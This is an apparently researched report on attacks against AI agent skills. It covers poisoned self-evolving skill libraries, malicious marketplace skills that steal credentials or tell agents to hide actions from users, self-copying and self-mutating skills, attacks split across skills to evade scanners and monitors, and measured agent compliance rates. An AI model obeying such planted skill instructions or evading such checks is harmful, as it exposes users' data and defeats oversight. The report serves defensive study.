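The study's test environment, SkillMisevo-Gym, deletes everything between tasks except the skill library, so any lasting change must have come through the skills. Its benchmark, SkillMisevo-Bench, has 525 tasks in 25 episodes. Each episode has three rounds, each alternating three harmful tasks with three related harmless ones, and ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. An attacker writes the harmful tasks, so this is not a test of pure accident, but the attacker can't see the library or the later tasks and doesn't design the records to mislead the evolver.

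The benchmark covers three ways a skill can lose an important distinction. It may attach an unsafe procedure to an ordinary label such as "monitoring". It may keep a useful routine but drop the limit on which data the routine may access. Or it may store a whole chain of collecting, processing and sending data when later tasks need only the first part.

All 21 combinations of agent and evolution method wrote unsafe skills. In 19, the agent retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session, and in 15, harm followed in that session. EvoSkill, which learns from failures, caused harm in 25% to 31% of the final tasks, depending on the agent. The test set-up counted a refused harmful request as a failure, so EvoSkill's evolver received the agent's refusals as problems to fix. SkillOpt never led to harm in the new session. All the agents ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7.

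Harm in the new session averaged 13.1% across the combinations, but fell to 1.5% when the researchers replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones. So in this benchmark, most of the harm came from the harmful tasks and little from self-editing alone.

In a further test with two of the combinations, harm occurred in 16.0% of final tasks before any harmful exposure, 35.3% after three harmful tasks and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% is hard to reconcile with the 4% that the same two combinations averaged in the harmless-only control, so the sharp rise after the first three tasks is better evidence than the exact levels.

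### Checking whether a lesson transfers

A filter for malicious intent or false statements would pass both the refund record and the renumbered table. A useful check has to test whether the proposed rule holds outside the conditions in which the agent learned it, using tasks that belong to U but not to V. For the pandas skill, that means trying it on a task where the original row numbers matter.

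Testing the agent on more tasks of the same kind won't reveal the problem, just as a held-out CertCheck task would not have exposed the disabled certificate check. How useful a lesson is can also be a poor guide to whether it is safe. In 12 of the 15 combinations that caused harm in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, the agent also completed more of its final tasks than an agent that had learned nothing.

Wang and colleagues tried two checks of this kind against OEP. In the first, the agent searched for a wider range of cases before storing a rule, which reduced attack success from 59.1% to 37.4% in maths, from 52.0% to 27.4% in medicine and from 71.9% to 46.5% in tool use. In the second, independent agents debated the proposed rule, which reduced the rates to 28.9%, 21.4% and 30.7% respectively. In maths, the search did hardly better than the auditor that had only read the material. A search helps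 only if it finds a case where the rule fails, and an agent that doesn't know what is wrong with a rule may not know where to look.

An evolver can also limit the damage by writing the original condition into the skill. For example, "renumber the rows if the task asks for new numbers" is safe, unlike "renumber the rows after filtering". Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that skill formation needs to preserve such conditions. This takes less work than searching for counterexamples, but the evolver has to identify the right condition, and SkillPoison's notes draw its attention away from that condition.

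### Telling an attack from an accident

A stored rule seldom shows whether someone planted it, because the text could be identical either way. An agent that gives refunds too freely may have learned to do so from one satisfied customer, or from someone who rated it highly to teach it the habit.

The source records provide more evidence, if the operator has kept them. OEP leaves a cluster of cases from one user in which departing from the same method ends in disaster. SkillPoison leaves notes that credit the same behaviour in run after run. Either pattern would justify suspicion, although an honest user with a fixed idea might produce a similar one.

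An investigator could also repeat the learning process without the suspect records. If the rule disappears, those records probably caused it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* does this on a large scale by replacing harmful tasks with harmless ones. For a single incident, the investigator would need the original records, the earlier version of the library and, because learning varies from run to run, several repeat runs. Shao and colleagues could trace the refund habit to a particular stretch of the log, but they could not have done the same for Absolute-Zero, because its safety declined gradually over 200 training steps with no single event to find.

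Even a successful replay shows only which records taught the lesson, not why somebody submitted them. The person who asked for the Git hook may have been an attacker, or a careless colleague who believed the address belonged to the team. An investigator would need evidence from outside the agent, such as a record of who controls the address, to tell which.

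## Malicious skills on public marketplaces

An attacker can easily publish a finished harmful skill on a public marketplace instead of relying on the evolver to write one. Anthropic introduced the common file format for skills in October 2025, and several dozen agent products now use it, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that one marketplace, SkillsMP, hosts more than 1.6 million skills. When the security company Snyk looked at ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there by supplying a single text file, without a security review or a code signature.

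### What each part of a skill can do

A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md. This file starts with a short header that gives the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts, reference files and sometimes a small machine-learning model.

At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a request arrives, the language model selects the skills whose descriptions fit and loads their full instructions. It opens a skill's other files only if the instructions require them.

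| Part | When it takes effect | What an attacker can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | From startup | Getting people or agents to choose the skill, for instance by imitating a popular one |
| Instructions | When the model judges the skill relevant | Giving the agent orders, including orders to hide something from the user |
| Scripts | When the instructions call for them | Running any code that the agent's permissions allow |
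| Bundled model | When a script runs it | Hiding a backdoor in the model's weights |

The agent's model normally sees a script's output but not its code, so it may not know what the script did. A model bundled with a skill is even harder to inspect because its file contains only numbers, and the model may sort documents correctly until one contains the attacker's trigger.

Nothing in the format ensures that a skill's instructions match its description. The user agrees to the actions the description leads them to expect, but the skill can direct the agent to do anything the agent is able to do. An optional field lets the publisher list the tools a skill may use, but the standard doesn't require agents to enforce the list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies it, while Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it.

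One approval also covers all later sessions, even if the publisher changes the skill after it is approved. Li and colleagues report that in December 2025, researchers ran real ransomware through a skill after a single approval.

Agents differ in how much authority they give a skill's text. Li and colleagues describe it as having the same authority as the system prompt, whereas *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that insert it as if the user had written it. In both designs, the model receives a stranger's instructions that aren't marked as untrusted.

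### The audit that confirmed 157 malicious skills

The most careful count comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries that index public GitHub projects without vetting them. They then narrowed the collection in three steps:

1. Pattern matching, supplemented by a language model that read the instructions, picked out 4,287 skills with suspicious features.
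2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network and file activity. This left 762 skills that had done something suspicious.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the others were legitimate tools, such as password managers, that handle sensitive data as part of their job.

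The 157 skills make up 0.16% of the collection, but the true share is higher. Liu and colleagues rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed, which scales up to about 80 more skills. Another 93.2% contained code that runs only under some condition, which the 60-second test never met. The audit doesn't establish how much of this dormant code was malicious. If all of it was, the malicious share of the collection would be about 4%. The researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that passed the first step.

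Across the 157 skills, the researchers labelled 632 flaws. The most common were downloading and running outside code (159), manipulating the agent's decisions (119) and collecting credentials (112). Most of the flaws (84.2%) were in SKILL.md, so a scanner that reads only the scripts would miss them. However, one publisher made 85 of the skills from a single template, each imitating a different brand, and these skills contained 370 of the 632 flaws. These figures therefore reflect that publisher's methods as much as those of attackers in general.

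Attackers mostly used one of two strategies. In 110 skills, they ran outside code, usually to steal data, without trying to override the agent's other instructions. In another 16, they overrode those instructions without running outside code. One of those 16 skills had the agent secretly copy the attacker on every email. Only 8 skills both ran outside code and overrode the agent's instructions.

Another malicious skill was a copy of a legitimate presentation tool. The attacker had added three lines that made the agent upload the user's files to an outside server. The file containing them was more than 480 lines long, so even someone who opened it might not have noticed them.

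The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them. Copies can remain in other projects and on the machines of people who had already installed them.

### Why estimates of prevalence differ

Other scans give quite different rates. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk, 2026) found 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. At least eight malicious skills were still on ClawHub when it was published. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, used a Gemini model to analyse more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills and judged hundreds of them malicious. In the largest scan, the security company ESET checked about 900,000 skills and labelled around 25,000 suspicious and more than 3,000 malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces,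 ESET Warns* (2026).

| Scan | Skills examined | Counted as malicious | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | 900,000 | More than 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| VirusTotal, February 2026 | 3,016 | Hundreds | At least 6% |

The scans covered different marketplaces and used different standards. Liu and colleagues required observable harmful behaviour, while VirusTotal relied on a model's assessment of each skill. VirusTotal scanned only OpenClaw skills, at a time when attackers were flooding ClawHub. None of these figures gives the risk of installing a particular skill.

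VirusTotal has since examined 35,878 skills, about twelve times as many as in February. This increase is in the number of skills examined, so it doesn't show whether malicious skills have become more common. *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), one of VirusTotal's October posts, covers malicious skills written to look harmless to reviewers.

### ClawHavoc and later campaigns

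The flood of malicious skills on ClawHub in early 2026 became known as ClawHavoc. The security company Antiy counted 1,184 malicious skills posing as legitimate ones, and Li and colleagues say the skills were meant to steal credentials.

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts, partly by recovering deleted versions. In 607 of them, the attacker disguised malware as another program that the skill needed. Two accounts had published 569 of the skills, and 247 skills targeted cryptocurrency.

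So far, the typical malicious skill delivers ordinary malware. Putting it in a skill helps the attacker because installing a helper program looks like a normal step in many tasks, so an agent may do it without question.

Only 12 of the 703 skills attacked the agent itself, for example by changing its goals or which instructions it obeys. These 12 are closer than the others to the planted rules that evolvers learn from poisoned experience. Their rarity is weak evidence that attackers avoid such methods, because the collection began with public reports and so over-represents attacks that somebody had noticed. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills already in use that change what an agent does in later sessions.

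In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several more malicious skills on ClawHub, including two that stole data from Macs. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a report by the security company Acronis. These counts may overlap with each other and with ClawHavoc, so adding them would be misleading.

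In a campaign that Zenity Labs described in August, attackers cloned existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these clones reached 1.7 million downloads. Li and colleagues describe a July campaign, also with 1.7 million downloads, that collected login keys and cloud credentials from developers' computers and automated build servers.

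Another campaign, TrojanPony, has been running since July. It offers "improved" copies of popular coding skills that install a Windows password stealer. The original account is gone, but ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the security company AIR still found the malicious files in 487 public repositories on 26 November. Of these, 413 were forks, copies that GitHub users make of one another's projects. One malicious skill was still on a marketplace, marked as having passed three independent security audits.

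### Downloads and victims

The total of 1.7 million downloads may overstate the number of victims. A build server may install the same skill every time it runs, and Li and colleagues point out that attackers can inflate download counts to make a skill look popular. Some users may have downloaded a clone before it contained malicious code and never updated it. An installed malicious skill does nothing until an agent loads it or a script runs, and even then the agent's permissions may block the harmful step.

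TrojanPony offers more direct evidence of harm. The attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add the malicious files to 20 repositories belonging to real developers, though the token was not necessarily stolen through a skill. For most campaigns, there is much stronger evidence that malicious skills are in circulation than of how many people they have harmed.

### Content that changes after review

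Checking a skill only before installation misses any changes the publisher makes afterwards, as the Zenity case shows. In June 2026, the company AIR demonstrated another weakness of such checks. It built a harmless skill that told the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address, then got it into popular marketplaces and advertised it. Constantin (2026) reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR then replaced the content at the address.

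AIR, which sells security products, says the skill reached 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, September 2026) checks AIR's account against the traces left on GitHub, including the skill file and the review it had passed, and separates what could be verified from what AIR reported about itself. The weakness is real however many agents the skill reached, because the scanners checked a file that stayed the same while the instructions it pointed to changed.

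The two weaknesses need different remedies. An agent can guard against an altered skill by storing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the skill's files, and refusing to load the skill if the files no longer match it. A hash check wouldn't have stopped AIR, because the skill's own files never changed. To stop AIR, the agent would have had to refuse instructions from outside the approved package, or treat them as new content that needs its own approval.

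### How often agents carry out malicious skills

Installing a malicious skill doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Li and colleagues note that models respond differently to identical attacks, and the controlled tests don't establish a single compliance rate.

Chen, Ji and colleagues ran malicious skills in containers that held a fake credential. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the credential in 1 of 150 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked it in 12 of 236. The comparison is rough because Gemini also faced kinds of attack that Claude did not.

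On attacks that used code, Claude showed signs of recognising the threat 69.3% of the time, compared with 29.6% for Gemini. However, Claude often warned about the skill but still carried out part of it. The leak rates exclude other kinds of harm, such as deleted files. Both models are older than the current leading ones.

Guo and colleagues used a model with its safety training removed to write thousands of malicious skills, then ran each one in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The intended behaviour appeared for 94.5% of the skills that hid their attack in code and 91.9% of those that split it between code and instructions.

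For attacks that used instructions alone, the figure was 75.8%, but this includes skills where the agent spotted the attack and refused, so it doesn't measure how often agents obeyed. Refusals counted because the purpose was to build a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners. In all three groups, the model could also revise a failed skill up to three times. The results still show that attacks in code work reliably once an agent runs the skill. Instructions work only if the model follows them each time, and they worked less often when they were better hidden.

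### Harm split across several skills

An attacker can also split an attack across several skills that each look harmless, a method called skill cascading. One skill might collect a project's settings into a report, and another might send reports to an outside address. Each has a legitimate use, but together they leak the settings.

*Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) found 213 working cases of this kind on systems that include OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex, according to SnipVote's *Skill cascading attacks evade agent scanners across 213 test cases* (2026). The cases got past scanners that examine one skill at a time and monitors that watch the agent as it runs. Because the total counts only working cases, it doesn't indicate how often such an attack would succeed.

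Checking every combination of skills soon becomes impractical. A library of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, before considering the order in which the agent uses them. It is more practical to track where sensitive data goes while the agent works, whichever skills it has loaded.

### What scanners catch and miss

Guo and colleagues tested nine skill scanners, some in more than one mode, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones that they treated as benign. They generated most of the malicious skills themselves, and these cover a much wider range of attacks than the 703 from ClawHub. The table shows five of the results.

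| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills wrongly flagged | ClawHub malicious skills caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | At least 92% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 98.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 74.0% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 77.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 87.9% |

The scanners that caught most attacks also raised many false alarms, which matters because malicious skills are rare. If 1 skill in 300 is malicious, roughly ESET's figure, a marketplace that scans 30,000 skills would have 100 malicious ones. Sentry's scanner would catch about 98 of them but would also flag some 7,000 harmless skills, so reviewers would see about 70 false alarms for each real attack. VirusTotal would raise only about 30 false alarms but would miss 78 of the malicious skills. The benign skills in Guo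 and colleagues' test were among the most downloaded on ClawHub, so the false-alarm rate may be different for more obscure ones.

VirusTotal did far better on the ClawHub skills because most of them used the fake-prerequisite trick. It caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. A company that tested scanners only on known attacks could easily choose one that does badly against new ones.

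Most scanners had the most trouble with attacks written only as instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of instruction-only attacks, and 35.8% of those that aimed to slip false or biased content into the agent's answers. Harmless skills also tell an agent what role to play and how to reply, so a scanner must determine whether an instruction serves the skill's stated purpose. Older tools built for other purposes could not replace these scanners. One prompt-injection detector flagged all 7,944 skills, including the harmless ones.

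*SkillsMetric* shows the limits of scanning skills without a language model. Its scanner adds five weighted scores for dangerous keywords, statistical oddities, data flows, unusual software imports, and mismatches between what a skill declares and what its code does. It caught 62.4% of 266 malicious skills made for the test. It detected 26 of the 28 that sent data to an outsider but none of the 11 that destroyed files, because the same commands appear in legitimate clean-up scripts. It also caught 5 of the 12 that manipulated the agent through text, all 5 of which also contained code.

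Chen, Ji and colleagues ran the scanner on 138,133 real skills, and it flagged 1.75% of them. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools.

These results suggest that scanners would struggle to detect the backdoors that evolvers learn from poisoned tasks. A rule such as "also update the payment account when this phrase appears" is a plain instruction that contains no suspicious code and resembles many legitimate business rules. Neither set of malicious test skills included any that an agent had learned from poisoned experience.

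### When the agent manages its own skills

In most of these incidents, a person could have looked at the skill before installing it, but a self-editing agent may find, install and change skills without asking anyone. Hermes Agent's default settings already let it rewrite its own skills without asking.

AI agents have already installed suspicious code inside corporate networks, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (August 2026). Researchers found 120 websites whose guidance files for AI systems pointed to names that nobody had registered. An attacker could register one of those names and put malware there. The attacker wouldn't have to advertise a skill or deceive a person, because the agent looks for the software itself.

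Human review was never a strong barrier. Few people would have spotted three extra lines in a presentation skill, and AIR's skill passed its review because it was harmless at the time. But requiring a person to approve each installation at least limits how many skills an agent can add. That person may also ask why an agent that edits invoices needs a program from an unknown publisher, and most scanners are bad at detecting this kind of mismatch between a skill and the agent's work.

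If an agent completes a task with a malicious skill, the evolver may also copy the harmful step into a new skill. The new skill would remain after the original was removed, just as SkillJack's skills remained after their source records were removed. Because it has a different name and text, a blocklist or stored fingerprint of the original wouldn't match it, and the marketplace wouldn't scan it unless somebody published it.

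## Malicious skills that the agent copies or rewrites

A malicious skill can spread through a library even if the agent never runs it. An agent that writes its own tools often uses stored skills as examples, and harmful code in an example may end up in the new tool. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-poisoning and measures how often coding agents do it and whether the copies outlast the original.

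The skills in the study are programs that the agent stores and can run later, like Voyager's, not folders of written instructions like those on ClawHub.

### Reusing a skill and creating one from it

On the reuse route, the agent finds the attacker's skill in the library and calls it by name. The harmful code is in the file the attacker submitted, so an operator who identifies that file can block or delete it. Any agent that uses outside tools is exposed to this attack, whether or not it edits itself.

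On the create route, the agent reads the attacker's skill and writes a new one for its current task. If the new skill reproduces the harmful code, the agent stores that code under a name it chose. The attacker's file never runs, and deleting it doesn't affect the copy.

Wu and colleagues tested only the create route. Their agent saw retrieved skills as text and couldn't call them, so it never reused one. The results therefore don't show how often an agent would copy a skill that it could call instead.

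### One infection, from publication to the second generation

The attacker starts with a small, useful tool, such as one that runs a project's tests, and adds code that sends passwords and keys to an outside server. A wrapper around this code makes it look like standard infrastructure that every tool needs. The attacker publishes the result and does nothing more. The infection then takes five steps:

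1. Retrieval: a developer asks the agent to fix a bug. The library search compares the request with the descriptions of the stored skills, not with their code, and returns the five closest matches. One is the attacker's.
2. Imitation: the agent writes a new tool for the bug, using the retrieved skills as templates. It copies the wrapper and the harmful code along with the useful parts.
3. Execution: the agent runs its new tool, which sends the developer's credentials to the attacker.
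4. Storage: the new tool enters the library as the agent's own work.
5. Second generation: on a later task, the search returns the agent's tool. The agent imitates it and stores another infected skill, even if somebody has removed the attacker's original in the meantime.

### How often agents copied the harmful code

Wu and colleagues added eight malicious skills to a library of 232 harmless ones. They gave six models 153 SWE-bench tasks that mentioned software-engineering tools and asked the agent to write a reusable tool for each task. The malicious code could send only fake credentials to a server on the same machine. The self-poisoning rate is the share of tasks on which the agent wrote and stored a new skill that reproduced the planted pattern.

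| Model | Self-poisoning rate | Rate of copying harmless versions | Rate when the attacker aimed at one kind of task | Five rounds after removal of the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 13.7% | 55.3% | Almost gone |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 37.3% | 11.8% | 55.3% | Roughly unchanged |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6% | 4.6% | 63.5% | Nearly doubled, to 68% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.5% | 2.0% | 35.3% | Slightly higher, at 29.4% |
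| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 0.7% | 35.3% | Down by half |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 2.0% | 47.1% | Almost gone |

The search returned a planted skill on 78.4% of the tasks, whichever model the agent used. The share of those tasks on which the agent copied the skill ranged from 25.9% with GPT-OSS to 53.3% with DeepSeek, and the copied code nearly always ran.

The wrapper accounts for most of DeepSeek's rate. As Wu and colleagues removed its three elements one by one, the rate fell from 41.8% to 28.8%, then to 22.2%, and finally to 11.1% with the harmful code alone. Harmless versions of the same skills had a similar rate, 13.7%, which suggests that DeepSeek copies from its templates without checking whether the code is harmful. Wu and colleagues tested no other model without the wrapper.

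The attack also depends on how well the planted skills fit the work. DeepSeek poisoned itself on 84% of the tasks from pytest, a testing tool, but on none from SymPy, a mathematics library. Across all 500 tasks in the benchmark, the rate was 25.8%. Planting a single skill still produced a rate of 19.6%. Cutting the number of harmless skills from 232 to 64 raised the rate to 60.1%, because fewer of them competed for the five places in the search results. Two widely used coding agents, OpenHands and Claude Code, had similar rates when running on DeepSeek.

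An attacker can make malicious skills better suited to one kind of task by rewriting only their names and descriptions. Wu and colleagues tried this on 85 tasks involving test fixtures, configuration files and text patterns. The combined rates were 12 to 27 percentage points higher than the general rates. The comparison is rough because the general rates come from all 153 tasks, some of which may be harder to attack.

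The highest infection rate was 86.7%, for Qwen3 on the test-fixture tasks, but that is 13 infections in only 15 tasks. Qwen3 also copied the harmless versions on 7 of the 15, and DeepSeek copied harmless versions on 9 tasks and malicious ones on 10. Targeting therefore adds less danger than the 86.7% rate suggests.

### How copies multiply and why some die out

The attacker planted 8 malicious skills, and the agents' libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many. GPT-OSS had the smallest increase, writing 31 infected skills over the 153 tasks for a total of 39. DeepSeek had the largest, writing 64 for a total of 72.

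These are all first-generation copies, because every task in this test started from the same library. To test whether copies would lead to further copies, Wu and colleagues ran five more rounds. After each round, the agent's new skills replaced half of the library's other entries, chosen at random. In one version of the test, the researchers removed the attacker's skills after the first round. The infection still persisted in three of the six models, and GPT-OSS ended with about half its initial infection rate.

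Wu and colleagues explain the spread with a formula like those used for epidemics:

ρ = c × q × φ

Here ρ is the average number of new infected skills that each existing one produces per round. q is the number of tasks per round that retrieve a given infected skill, c is the chance that the agent copies the skill once retrieved, and φ is the share of new skills that the library keeps.

Suppose six tasks per round retrieve each infected skill, the agent copies it half the time, and the library keeps half of the new skills. Then ρ = 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5, so 8 infected skills become 12, then 18, then 27. If only two tasks retrieve each one, ρ is 0.5 and the 8 become 4, then 2, then 1.

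An infected copy can affect later tasks only if the search returns it. DeepSeek copied more readily than any other model, but its tools were so specific that, once the originals were gone, the search returned no infected tool on any of 765 tasks. Qwen3 and Gemma wrote general-purpose helpers that kept matching new tasks.

However, the formula explains the outcome better than it predicts it. Using first-round measurements, it gave a ρ of 5.5 for DeepSeek, whose infection died out, and 7.3 for Qwen3, whose infection rate grew by about 15% per round. The measurements treated each infected skill separately, but skills in a real library compete for the same places in the search results.

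The spread of infection also depends on how fast the library changes. In a version of the test where the attacker's skills stayed available, DeepSeek's infection rate didn't grow when a quarter of the library changed each round, but it reached 60.1% and was still rising when three-quarters changed. Replacing half the library at a time is drastic, and a library that keeps its old skills might dilute the copies more.

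A skill similar to this worm, but cruder, is already in public use. VirusTotal (2026) describes a skill that is presented as a "collective consciousness" for AI agents and contains instructions for the agent to spread it.

### Why checks on submitted skills miss the copies

Most existing defences inspect what the attacker submits or watch for calls to known malicious skills. Wu and colleagues proved that such a defence can't reduce copying once the agent has retrieved a planted skill, because it never checks the new skill that the agent writes. In their tests, a blocklist naming every planted skill flagged none of 275 infected copies.

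Scanning the agent's own code can help but is unreliable. One scanner flagged 85% of the copies, but only 7% after the researchers changed one line of the harmful code.

The timing of the check also matters, because a filter applied when skills are saved can stop an attack from spreading without preventing the first theft. One such filter kept every copy of the original attack out of the library, but the harmful code had already run on 49 of the 153 tasks because the agent tried out each tool before saving it.

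### An instruction against copying

Wu and colleagues' main defence is the counter-prompt, a short addition to the agent's standing instructions. It warns that code in retrieved skills may be falsely described as mandatory, and tells the agent to copy such code only if the task needs it.

With this instruction, the self-poisoning rate on the 153 tasks fell to 1.3% or less for every model, and none of the harmful code ran. The highest rate in any test was 6.7%, from one infection in Devstral's 15 test-fixture tasks. The rate also stayed at or below 1.3% when the researchers rewrote the wrapper in several ways to get around the instruction. They didn't test an attacker who knows the exact text and designs a wrapper against it.

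The instruction has to be specific. Two vaguer warnings to be careful left DeepSeek's rate at about 30%.

The drawback is that agents also copy harmless helper code less often. DeepSeek's rate of copying it fell from 13.7% to 2.0%, and Devstral's from 11.8% to 6.5%. The other four models had rarely copied any. DeepSeek therefore loses most of the benefit of reusing code from a skill library, although some of the code it copied may have been useless.

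Task completion didn't fall significantly for any model, but a task counted as complete if the agent submitted any solution within 15 steps, even an incorrect one. The tests therefore don't show whether the solutions got worse.

### A signed quarantine

The counter-prompt works only if the model follows it. Wu and colleagues also propose a gate that doesn't depend on the model and that divides the skill library in two. The agent can search only the first part, where a trusted curator signs every skill. The agent's own skills go into the second part, which is a quarantine.

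Wu and colleagues proved that under this design, an infected skill written by the agent has a negligible chance of reaching a later task, whichever model or wrapper is involved. The proof requires a signature that nobody can forge, and it makes five further assumptions:

- The search returns only skills that have the curator's signature on their full record and appear in a log that the curator controls.
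- The agent can't obtain the signing key, add to the log or get the curator to sign its skills.
- The agent's skills stay in quarantine for as long as the guarantee is to hold.
- Any original malicious skill in the signed part got there by some other failure, which the guarantee doesn't cover.
- Stored skills can reach the model only through the search, and not through chat history, memory summaries or error messages.

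Much depends on the third assumption, that the agent can never retrieve its own skills. This prevents it from copying them, but also from learning from them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a curator could review the agent's skills and release the good ones, but then safety would depend on how often the curator makes mistakes. The fifth assumption is also hard to meet for agents that routinely summarise their past work.

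Even a perfect quarantine wouldn't stop the agent from running an infected tool on the task it wrote the tool for. A malicious original in the signed part could also keep producing first-generation copies, though these couldn't multiply. Wu and colleagues did not test the gate in a running agent.

### Skills that change after the first task

Some malicious skills alter their own files. *SKILLHARM* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 879 attacks, including 192 self-mutating skills. These do no visible harm on the first task but change the skill package so that a later task goes wrong.

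A skill for comparing PDF reports could include a script with a hidden function. On the first task, the agent runs the script and gets a correct comparison, but the script also rewrites another file in the package. On the next task, the agent loads the rewritten file, which contains an instruction to remove the protection from a private folder.

The attacker's script makes this change, not an evolver learning from experience. But the result resembles a poisoned self-edit, because the harmful text first appears on the victim's machine, after any marketplace scan. Guo and colleagues found a related skill in public use. After one activation, it made every later session download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never called the skill again.

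The self-mutating attacks in SkillHarm use 12 pairs of tasks and six skills, and cover 12 kinds of harm, such as data theft and sabotage. All the attacks use the same method to change the package. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 designed them. A second agent discarded flawed ones, including those with an unconvincing cover story, so the results apply to well-made attacks.

Ning and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and agent program. They carried the altered package from the first task to the second and counted the attack as successful if the intended harm had occurred by the end of the second task. The table compares this attack with ordinary malicious skills, whose content doesn't change.

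| Agent program and model | Success, unchanging skill | Success, self-mutating skill | Success once the agent opened the harmful file | Refusals, self-mutating skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 69.3% | 77.4% | 1.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 65.6% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 51.6% | 70.2% | 2.1% |
| OpenCode, Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9% | 51.6% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
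| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 45.8% | 61.4% | 0.5% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 42.4% | 58.8% | 3.6% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 48.8% | 32.8% | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 9.4% | 41.5% | 14.1% |

The fourth column applies only to self-mutating skills.

### Failed attacks that the agent never noticed

Many attacks failed because the agent never opened the harmful file, not because it resisted. When Opus 4.7 in Claude Code opened the file, the attack succeeded 41.5% of the time. The overall success rate of attacks on it was 9.4%, which makes it look the safest, but in at least three-quarters of its runs it neither carried out the attack nor refused it.

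The agent program also affects how often attacks succeed. When Ning and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 in OpenCode instead of Claude Code, the success rate of self-mutating attacks rose from 9.4% to 39.5%. An update that makes an agent consult its skills more thoroughly could therefore make it less safe, even with the same model. The size of that effect is uncertain, because attacks might succeed less often in the runs where the agent currently does not open the file.

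Agents refused less often when the attack was split between two tasks, the first of which gives them little reason for suspicion. Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.3% of the unchanging skills but only 2.1% of the self-mutating ones, and Kimi K2.6's refusal rate fell from 20.0% to zero.

A monitoring model that reviewed each of the agent's steps was better at detecting the attacks, but it also blocked runs in which the attack failed. GPT-5.6 Terra missed 12% of the successful self-mutating attacks and blocked 40% of the failed ones. Sonnet 5 missed 44% and blocked 14%. Some of those blocks may have been justified, because the skill was malicious even when the attack failed.

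### Freezing skills, and the files that remain

*Practice Makes Unsafe* and the attacks on evolvers concern changes that the agent means to make, but a self-mutating skill depends on a change that nobody requested, so an operator could forbid it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that an agent should be unable to alter a skill after loading it. Any attempted change, including one made through a script, would need a person's approval and a log entry, and the new version would have to pass verification before the next session. Ning and colleagues did not test such a rule.

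A change to a skill's files is a clear warning in an agent with fixed skills, but it is normal in an agent that rewrites its own skills, such as Hermes Agent. The operator of such an agent would also have to know whether the learning process or a skill's script made each change.

Even if skills cannot change, harm can pass between sessions through the documents and databases that agents produce. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of malicious skills that work together this way. In one case, the first skill has the agent put a request for an extra upload in a summary of customer records. In a later session, the second skill has the agent carry out that request, which sends a copy of the summary to the attacker.

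The attacker has to get both skills installed, which is harder than planting one. With both installed, the intended harm occurred in 46.7% to 77.4% of 270 cases, depending on the model. In 35.6% to 61.1% of cases, the harm came through the saved file as planned. False facts carried over this way more reliably (61.0% overall) than planted instructions (49.5%).

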